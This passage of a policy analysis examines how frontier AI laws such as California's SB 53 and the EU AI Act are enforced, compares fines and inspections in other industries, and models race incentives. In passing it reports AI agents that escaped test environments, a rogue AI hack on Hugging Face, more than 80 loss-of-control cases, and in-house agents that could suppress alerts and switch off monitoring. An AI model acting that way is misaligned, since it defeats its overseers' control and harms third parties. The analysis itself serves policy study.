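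That answer may not help much in court. SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it publishes under the law, and OpenAI describes the May document as focused on specific regulatory obligations. The company would have a better defence if it had assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. The state could check whether it assigned them by demanding the internal records. Even with that defence, SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, so the missing loss-of-control assessment could be a violation in itself. If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

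California has not announced a penalty for either complaint. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself, because SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). OpenAI continued to release more capable models, with no public sign that the complaints delayed any of them.

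### Investigations in California, New York and Washington

California acted faster after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued about seven weeks later, four months after the attack, mainly under laws much older than SB 53. SB 53 did not cover the attack because, with no reported injuries, it did not count as a critical safety incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

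OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential data, as in the July attack. OpenAI may have concluded that such monitoring is necessary. It also has a commercial reason to support the rule, since it was already strengthening its own safeguards and the law would make its rivals pay for similar ones.

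Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to users. Florida filed what its attorney general's office called the first state lawsuit against the company, alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and marketed it to children. At least eight states were suing over the company's chatbots by mid-November, the Associated Press reported. A victory would show that a state can win a case against a leading developer, but it would do little to test the laws on catastrophic risk, because the claims concern harms such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

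The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has also opened an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. A fine is unlikely to come soon, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company violates the order. An earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI, begun in 2023 over data security and false statements about people, has led to no publicly known penalty.

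New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. A new enforcement unit, ASSET, will lead the attorney general's work on the act and lend technical experts to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The attorney general's office has also encouraged employees of AI companies to report wrongdoing. It can already act against fraud, hacking and poor data security, so it could bring a case like California's before the RAISE Act takes effect.

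### The European Union's requests for information

The European Commission's AI Office first used its powers over general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, less than a month after they took effect. The legal publisher Mondaq describes two groups of formal requests for information:

- questions to developers of advanced models about safety, security, evaluation by outside experts and monitoring after release;
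- questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them.

A request for information is legally binding, although it does not accuse the developer of anything. A developer that ignores it or gives a misleading answer can be fined as heavily as one that breaks the underlying safety rules. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the office about its developer, which gives the office a source of information besides the developer.

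The companies answered the first requests. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

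The European Commission has more power over AI developers than it had in the spring. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that officials depended on developers to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered them its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model. The Commission can now fine Anthropic if the company obstructs an official evaluation. By early December, four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal investigation under the rules for general-purpose models.

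### Italy's fine on OpenAI

European data-protection authorities have had the power to fine companies for much longer. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

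In December 2024, almost 21 months after its order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failed to notify it of a data breach and lacked proper age checks. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, Reuters reported, three years after the investigation began.

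OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. But the company earned revenue worldwide from the model it had trained on this data, so its Italian sales understate what it gained. If a developer has to retrain a model to remove one country's data, complying is cheaper only if the fine exceeds the cost of retraining. A national authority that considers only domestic sales will set its fines too low to meet that threshold.

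### Uncollected fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a face-recognition service to the police. Its case shows what can happen when a regulator fines a company that has no offices or assets in the regulator's jurisdiction, although Clearview is not a frontier developer.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
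| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the earlier order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million; a tribunal overturned it in 2023, and a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025 |

Clearview's EU fines add up to €95.7 million, and regulators appear to have collected none of it. The company maintains that European law does not apply to it. France went furthest to put pressure on it. The French regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of people in France, fined it when it did not respond, and set a further penalty of €100,000 a day. The regulator later demanded €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at that rate, and Clearview appears not to have paid that either.

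The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in October 2025, partly because the fines had not worked. Managers who could be arrested while travelling in Europe have a reason to respond even if the company does not.

Clearview settled a privacy class action in the United States by giving the claimants a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, because it did not have the cash for a comparable payment. A judge approved the deal in March 2025. The claimants will receive money only if the company is sold, lists its shares or raises the cash in some other way, so they now benefit if it grows.

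OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily copy Clearview, because both have offices and many paying customers in Europe. A developer without offices or many paying customers there could, including one that releases its models for anyone to download.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The largest payment in the record went to authors and publishers. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. He then let the authors sue on behalf of a large class. US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the final list of works in the class action contained about 480,000, so a jury could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion.

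Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, about $3,100 per work, in four instalments over about two years. The authors disclosed the sum on 5 September 2025, three days after Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement equalled 11.5 percent of that funding round.

Anthropic's revenue run rate had risen from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August. The settlement equaled nearly four months of revenue at the August rate. By May 2026, Anthropic was earning that amount in about 12 days. The settlement did not require the company to withdraw or retrain any model, and its growth has not been visibly interrupted.

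A payment this large could deter some developers from piracy. If buying and scanning each book had cost $30, Anthropic could have acquired the 480,000 works legally for about $14 million, roughly 1 percent of the settlement. A developer today would save money by piracy only if it thought the chance of paying such a settlement was below 1 percent, or if piracy brought its model to market sooner and the time saved was very valuable. The settlement may have discouraged other developers, but it did not cause Anthropic's own switch to buying and scanning printed books, which began in 2024, before the authors sued.

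The case also had advantages that a safety case would lack. Anthropic's own records showed what it had downloaded, each copied book had an identifiable owner, and the law set minimum damages for each book. When a developer skips a safety test, no equivalent owner can bring a claim, and the state laws set only maximum penalties. If California could recover $3,100 for each of 480,000 violations of SB 53, the law would be a serious financial threat even to Anthropic.

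### New York City's audit law for hiring software

No frontier developer has yet gone through an audit under Illinois's law, so the closest American precedent is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

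In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 percent).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may use tools the law doesn't cover, since it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its software does this and doesn't have to publish its conclusion. An outsider who finds no audit report therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

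The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's help line to ask about automated hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

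A job applicant rarely knows that software rejected them, and is even less likely to know that the employer should have published an audit of it. Regulators who rely on complaints will therefore find few violations, however many there are. People harmed because an AI developer skipped a safety test would be at least as unlikely to complain.

Illinois has avoided the worst of this problem because its law has fixed thresholds and a register, so officials can list the companies that owe a report and notice when one is missing. Checking whether a report is accurate will be harder. The Comptroller's auditors found 16 more potential cases than the city had just by rechecking public information, but an Illinois official may have to see a developer's confidential material.

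### Why there have been so few penalties

The lack of fines does not prove that the frontier laws do not work, because a law that every developer obeyed would produce no fines either. To find out whether enforcement changes conduct, researchers would need to compare developers that face it with similar ones that do not, as the experiment in Gujarat compared two groups of factories. Frontier AI has no such comparison group, because SB 53 began to apply to every large developer in California on the same day and developers elsewhere differ in too many other ways. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but it was under pressure from customers, the press and its own researchers as well as from the state.

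One explanation for why authorities have imposed so few penalties is that the laws are new. Wiener said in February that it was too early to judge SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Italy took almost 21 months to fine OpenAI, and the authors' case against Anthropic took a year to settle. By that standard, California is not late with a penalty for a model released in February 2026, and neither is the European Commission after four months. But newness does not explain the weak enforcement that the Comptroller found in New York City more than two years after enforcement began.

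Another possibility is that violations are hard to detect. The best evidence comes from losses of control over AI agents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted more than 80 such cases to California, which says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Even an honest developer can miss incidents. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. But detection was not the obstacle in the two Midas complaints, because a small non-profit found the alleged violations by reading published documents.

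Authorities may also be unwilling to act. California has a financial reason for caution. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, this money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. In a December 2025 executive order, the Trump administration also pressed states not to regulate AI.

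California's lawsuit against OpenAI is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to confront the company. The state's attorney general had also planned since late 2025 to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The attorney general is more plausibly reluctant to sue under SB 53, whose low penalties may not justify a long case about how OpenAI read its own framework, especially if the office can seek more money and a court order under an older law.

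Some of the most serious conduct may not have broken any rule in SB 53. More investigators or larger fines would not help in those cases, because the legislature would first have to change what the law requires of developers, as OpenAI has proposed.

For the frontier laws, newness is the best-supported explanation so far, but it will weaken with time. The September complaint should help to distinguish it from the other explanations, because the alleged omission is visible in published documents and California is already investigating the company. If, by the end of 2027, the state has neither brought a case nor explained its decision, difficulty of detection will not be a good explanation, and it will be more reasonable to conclude that the state doesn't think such violations are worth pursuing.

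## What fines and inspections have done in other industries

Older industries have thousands of workplaces under the same rules and many years of records, so researchers can compare firms that faced enforcement with similar firms that did not. Frontier AI has no such comparison group. In several of these studies, inspections, fines or bad publicity improved conduct. In other cases, a fine made conduct worse, or a company paid billions and kept growing.

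### Random safety inspections

California's workplace safety regulator used to pick some firms at random for inspection from industries with many injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the regulator did not pick, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

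The study's design is slightly weaker than its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. For this reason, a US Department of Labor review with the same title as the paper rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

The same researchers later found a better test in a lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) often used between 2001 and 2010 to decide which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces in the lottery. Those selected for inspection had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over the next few years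 than those not selected. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The 3 percent figure understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never visited about a fifth of the selected workplaces and visited about a quarter of those not selected within three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that an inspection prevents 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. An inspection cost the agency only about $3,400, so inspections are good value even at the smaller estimate.

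These studies are valuable because they measure injuries, which the rules exist to prevent, and not just violations. Nobody could run a similar study on catastrophic AI risk, because frontier AI has a handful of developers and no catastrophes to count. Even with more than 13,000 workplaces, the lottery could barely distinguish a 3 percent improvement from chance. The studies weaken the claim that inspections must hurt a business, but they concern hazards that an inspector can see and an employer can fix, such as a missing guardrail. Fixing those rarely means holding back a product.

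### Fines on paper mills

OSHA inspectors can also issue penalties, so the inspection studies do not show the effect of fines alone. There is better evidence from American paper mills, which discharge waste water into rivers. The larger mills must report every month how much pollution the water contains. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. The mills violated their pollution limits 423 times, but the authorities imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

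The researchers estimated how fining any mill in a state changed each mill's probability of breaking its limit in a given month, accounting for inspections, production and the mill's own record. In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 percent across the state, and in the second year it was still about 27 percent lower. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

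Only a little over 2 percent of mills were already breaking a limit in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction means fewer than one mill in a hundred. The effect is still surprisingly large for such small fines. Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that a mill doesn't know how willing its regulator is to punish anyone, and learns from what happens to its neighbours. In Becker's terms, fining one mill raises every mill's estimate of p, the probability of a penalty.

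The size of the fine mattered much less. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1 percent larger fine reduced violations by 0.11 percent. If that held for large changes too, doubling a fine would reduce violations by only about 7 percent. This suggests that a first successful case under the frontier AI laws could change developers' expectations more than a moderate increase in the maximum penalty would.

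Regulators did not choose which mills to fine at random, so the effect of the fines is uncertain. A state that fined a mill may have become stricter in other ways at the same time, and mills may have responded to that. Mills also reported their own pollution, so they could have responded to a fine by lying. The researchers checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, which would suggest lying at other times, and found no sign that they did. Employees who falsified a report could go to prison, which presumably discouraged lying.

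*When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution at 116 paper mills between 1979 and 1990, found that enforcement improved compliance overall, but that plants belonging to larger firms reacted less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If frontier developers resemble these larger firms, an annual audit will influence them less than a case brought by an attorney general. This is only weak evidence, because AI developers differ greatly from paper companies of the 1980s.

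### Publicity about violations

If firms learn from one another's penalties, a regulator can increase the effect of a penalty by publicizing it. OSHA did this in 2009, when its head office instructed regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Where the cut-off was $40,000, a workplace with $41,000 in penalties would usually appear in the local newspaper and one with $39,000 would not, though the two were probably about equally dangerous. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses the cut-off as a natural experiment, comparing what happened near workplaces just above it with what happened near those just below.

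After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of a paper by Johnson. They also had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

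The figure of 210 inspections depends on assumptions about how many workplaces notice a press release and how much a typical inspection achieves. Johnson's 2017 draft of the paper gave a deliberately cautious estimate of at least 40. The evidence that the effect is large is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

Employers improved safety after a press release only where labour unions were strong. Johnson measured union strength by a county's rate of union membership and by whether its state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. Unions probably matter because bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions only if they have some bargaining power.

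Reputation can discipline AI developers only if somebody cares about a violation and can punish the company for it. At a frontier developer, that could be its researchers, who have scarce skills and can move to a rival. Customers have more power but less interest in dangers that fall on outsiders. Publicity is also less likely to tell a developer something it doesn't know. The manager of a small factory may never think about OSHA until he reads about a neighbour's penalty in the newspaper, whereas a leading AI developer employs lawyers to follow what the attorney general does. It would learn little from a press release unless the release reported something new, such as a state's first penalty under a frontier law.

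### A fine that made parents later

The best-known evidence against fines comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being at least ten minutes late. The other four made no change.

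| Average number of late pick-ups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8 | 10 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16 | 9 |
| After the centres removed it (weeks 17–20) | 19 | 8 |

Lateness roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. A popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about being late and then came to see lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also propose that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, the contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might fear something serious, such as losing the child's place. Parents learned from the fine that the worst they could expect was a bill for 10 shekels, and removing it did not restore their uncertainty.

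A frontier AI law could have the same effect. Before California passed SB 53, a developer that misled the public about its safety precautions could only guess at the consequences. Now it knows that the act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. But California's lawsuit against OpenAI, brought mainly under older laws, shows that a developer can't assume $1 million is the most it will pay. A federal law that replaced those laws with a modest fine would be much more like the day-care centre's fine.

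The Haifa result may not be typical. Later survey experiments asked online respondents about a similar day-care situation. Respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late, and their answers returned to where they started once the fine ended. Surveys of what people say they would do can't refute an experiment on what people did, but they are a reason for caution. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has the effect seen in Haifa, and they expect a very large one would stop lateness.

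Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013, and lateness fell, the opposite of what happened in Haifa. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups dropped from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had designed the fine with parents' help and explained it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude the child. Because the town did all of this at once and had no control group, nobody can tell which part worked. The last resort may have mattered, though, because Gujarat's pollution regulator also had one, the power to close a plant, while the Haifa centres had announced nothing beyond the fine.

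### The largest penalties on Facebook and Google

In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook, now called Meta, $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order to protect users' privacy. This was by far the largest privacy penalty in American history. When newspapers reported on 12 July that the FTC had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares rose by almost 2 percent, which added about twice the amount of the penalty to the company's market value.

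Share prices respond to surprises, and Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. The rise in July shows that they had feared something worse, perhaps tighter limits on how the company could use data, but it does not show that the penalty was harmless. Still, investors evidently did not think the settlement would damage the business.

The European Commission has fined Google several times for abusing its market power. The table compares the first three fines with the one on Facebook, using the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

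| Penalty | Share of the preceding year's revenue | Revenue growth in the year of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019: $5 billion (privacy) | 9 percent | 27 percent |
| Google, 2017: €2.42 billion (shopping search) | 3 percent | 23 percent |
| Google, 2018: €4.34 billion (Android) | 4 percent | 23 percent |
| Google, 2019: €1.49 billion (advertising) | 1 percent | 18 percent |

All but the last of these fines were at least 3 percent of the company's revenue, the maximum that the EU's AI Act normally allows. None visibly interrupted the company's growth. Google handled more than 90 percent of general internet searches in most European countries when the Commission investigated it, and its share of the European market was still around 90 percent in 2025. The courts later reduced the Android fine slightly and annulled the advertising fine five years after the Commission imposed it.

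Market share is an imperfect measure of whether these fines worked. The Commission accused Google of favouring its own shopping service and forcing phone makers to install its apps, and ordered it to stop. Google then changed how it displayed shopping results and began offering European Android users a choice of search engine. Most people may have preferred Google anyway, and there is no comparison group to show what its share would have been otherwise. The safest reading is that fines of this size did not reverse an established lead.

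Facebook's conduct after 2019 is also disputed. The settlement required new privacy controls, regular outside assessments and personal certifications by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied, based partly on gaps that the outside assessor had found. Meta, which says it has spent billions of dollars on privacy since the settlement, rejected the allegation. If the FTC is right, a penalty of 9 percent of revenue did not secure full compliance, but the outside assessments helped expose the problem, as mandatory audits should.

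France's data-protection authority had more success on a narrower point. It fined Google €100 million in December 2020 over its use of cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, and another €150 million in January 2022. The second decision also ordered Google to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them within three months, or pay €100,000 for each day it was late. Google announced a "reject all" button that April. The daily amount was trivial for the company, so the specific instruction and the threat of a third fine probably mattered more. Google could also comply by adding a button, which costs far less than changing its business model.

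### What a rule or a penalty does to competitors

A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small companies most. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million and 0.04 percent for one with revenue of $47 billion. A penalty costs only the company that broke the rule, so its rivals should gain. Research on privacy law and on carmakers suggests that both effects can be more complicated.

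The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to every company that handles Europeans' personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) examined the law's effect on vendors, the outside firms that websites hire to sell advertising, host videos and measure their audience. They checked which vendors more than 27,000 websites used throughout 2018, connecting as if from France.

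One week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors, and the vendor market had become 17 percent more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most. The study suggests that websites may regard a large vendor as a better product or a smaller legal risk. The law strengthened the two largest companies in online advertising relative to their competitors, at least for a while, although many people had expected it to restrain them.

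By the end of the year, the overall number of vendors and market concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, which regulators criticised most, websites still used 6 percent fewer vendors and the market was 6.3 percent more concentrated. No regulator had fined a website over these practices by then, and the first such fines came at the end of 2020. Companies may have prepared for large fines, seen none and relaxed. But websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, so some of the recovery may have been ordinary growth.

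Unlike the GDPR, the frontier AI laws exempt smaller developers from the most expensive duties, so the direct costs fall on the leading developers. But the exemption could also lose smaller developers business. A bank choosing an AI supplier, for example, may prefer a large developer that can show it an audit report over a start-up that has none because the law did not require one.

Garrett Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than websites with a large share. They suspect this was because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a company with few European users risks a large fine for a small market. The EU's AI Act also ties its maximum fines to worldwide revenue, so a developer that earns little in Europe might keep its newest model out of Europe. That would protect Europeans from direct use of the model but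 leave the rest of the developer's business unchanged.

The clearest evidence on how penalties affect a company's rivals comes from Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that it had designed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. It paid more than $20 billion in the United States alone. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that other German carmakers, including BMW and Mercedes-Benz, sold 34.6 percent fewer cars a year in the United States than they would have without the scandal. It also found that buyers valued these carmakers' vehicles at $2,057 less on average.

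In an earlier version of the paper, Bachmann and colleagues found that some buyers did leave Volkswagen for other German brands, but that damage to the reputation of German cars in general outweighed this gain, and a move away from diesel made the losses worse. They estimated that the other German brands lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. The buyers' suspicion had some basis, since the parent company of Mercedes-Benz agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated on emissions tests for its own diesel cars.

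The diesel emissions scandal cost Volkswagen a great deal of money and pushed it towards electric vehicles, but the company quickly recovered its market position. In 2016 it sold more vehicles worldwide than any other carmaker, helped by strong sales in China, where it had sold few diesel cars.

When an AI developer's violation becomes public, its rivals will gain customers only if customers believe those rivals are safer. OpenAI has argued that every major laboratory faces the problem of controlling its agents. A customer who accepts this has no reason to switch, though it may use less AI overall. Developers that had complied would then lose some business too, and the violator would lose fewer customers to them.

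The shared loss could also be useful, because companies that suffer from one another's accidents have a reason to agree on standards and report competitors that ignore them. German carmakers had the same reason, but a small American non-profit and researchers at West Virginia University, not rival carmakers, exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

### How far the results carry over to AI developers

The paper mills learned from fines on their many neighbours. The 24 fines amount to one for every 81 years of a mill's operation, and at that rate five frontier developers would see a fine about once every 16 years, far too rarely to learn anything about a regulator from it. For them to learn from fines, an attorney general would have to act on a much larger share of violations than the pollution authorities did. But five developers watch one another far more closely than 217 mills could, so each would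 notice a single fine at once. The effect on the mills also fell by more than half in the second year, and AI developers can release several new generations of models in a year.

A more serious obstacle to applying these findings to AI is that compliance can be harder to measure. A mill's permit set a numerical limit, and anyone could compare it with the figure the mill reported each month. Some duties in the frontier laws are almost as clear, such as reporting an incident on time or running a promised test, and the studies give fair reason to expect that fines would improve compliance with these. They give much less reason to expect this for duties that depend on judgement, such as having adequate safeguards, because a developer that does not know what counts as adequate cannot learn much from a rival's penalty.

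If the state enforces only the clear duties, punishing late reports but never weak safeguards, a developer may hire more people to file reports on time and leave its safety research as it is. OSHA avoided some of this problem because employers also report injuries, so researchers could check whether injuries fell along with violations. AI regulators have no comparable count of harm, although a broader duty to report near misses would provide part of one.

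The greatest difference may be the cost of compliance. A mill could usually stay within its limit through maintenance and attention, and the workplaces in the OSHA lottery became safer without any measurable loss of business. Fines in the tens of thousands of dollars were enough because obeying was cheap. Similar results are plausible where an AI developer can comply by running one more test or filing a report. Even billion-dollar penalties changed the least in the cases of Google and Facebook, whose lead in search and use of personal data were worth far more to them than a paper mill saved by neglecting a filter.

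## Why a penalty may not slow the developer that is ahead

Small fines worked on paper mills because obeying was cheap, but an AI developer might have to give up its lead in order to obey. The argument that a penalty will not slow a developer in that position has four premises:

- whoever wins the race gets a very large prize;
- complying takes time, and lost time lowers a developer's chance of winning;
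- the penalty is small beside the prize, or comes after the race is over;
- the leader can afford to pay.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the premise about time. It notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The premises about the prize and the penalty are harder to judge because they depend on how the race ends.

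### What the leader weighs

In Becker's test, a fine deters a violation when p × F is greater than the gain. In a race, most of the gain is a better chance of winning. Let B be the prize, Δ the amount by which the violation raises the developer's probability of winning, and A the part of the added accident costs that the developer itself expects to bear. The violation pays if

Δ × B > p × F + A

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth $500 billion and that skipping a long series of safety tests raises a developer's chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent. Those 10 percentage points are worth $50 billion. If the state punishes half of all violations and A is zero, the fine must exceed $100 billion to deter the developer. A $3 million fine, the largest the state laws allow for a single violation, would deter the developer only if skipping the tests improved its chances by less than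 three in a million.

Liability for accidents deters a developer less when it can't pay for all the damage. If skipping the tests adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion accident, it adds $20 billion to society's expected loss. A developer that can pay at most $200 billion adds only $4 billion to its own expected loss, so the fine must still exceed $92 billion to deter it.

Ten percentage points in the chance of winning is a lot to gain from one violation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers and assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Ten points then correspond to a head start of roughly half a year. If the three developers were equal, a one-month delay would lower one developer's chance of winning by about 1.6 points, worth $8 billion, and the fine would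 have to exceed $16 billion to make it accept the delay. Gan chose the 2.5 figure to make the developers in the model race at an assumed speed, rather than estimating it from data.

The state may also find it hard to collect from a developer that loses the race. Suppose a developer could pay a fine of this size only out of the prize. In the example it wins 40 percent of the time after skipping the tests, so a state that punishes half of all violations collects in only 20 percent of cases, and the fine must exceed $250 billion. But a winner cannot pay more than its $500 billion prize. If the state punished fewer than a quarter of violations, no fine that a winner could pay would be enough. A larger prize would not change that fraction, because it would increase the gain from skipping the tests and the winner's ability to pay by the same proportion. For very large prizes, a state therefore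 cannot make up for weak detection with larger fines, although Becker's analysis would otherwise suggest that it can.

### A distant leader and a close race

The inequality applies to any developer, but a developer far ahead of its rivals may lose little by waiting. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this case. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at zero. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

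Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by L and has safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − L, which would give it a working AI with probability s − L. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. Holding back is better as long as s is no more than L/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as L/e and still win, and once its lead is as large as e, it can take every precaution.

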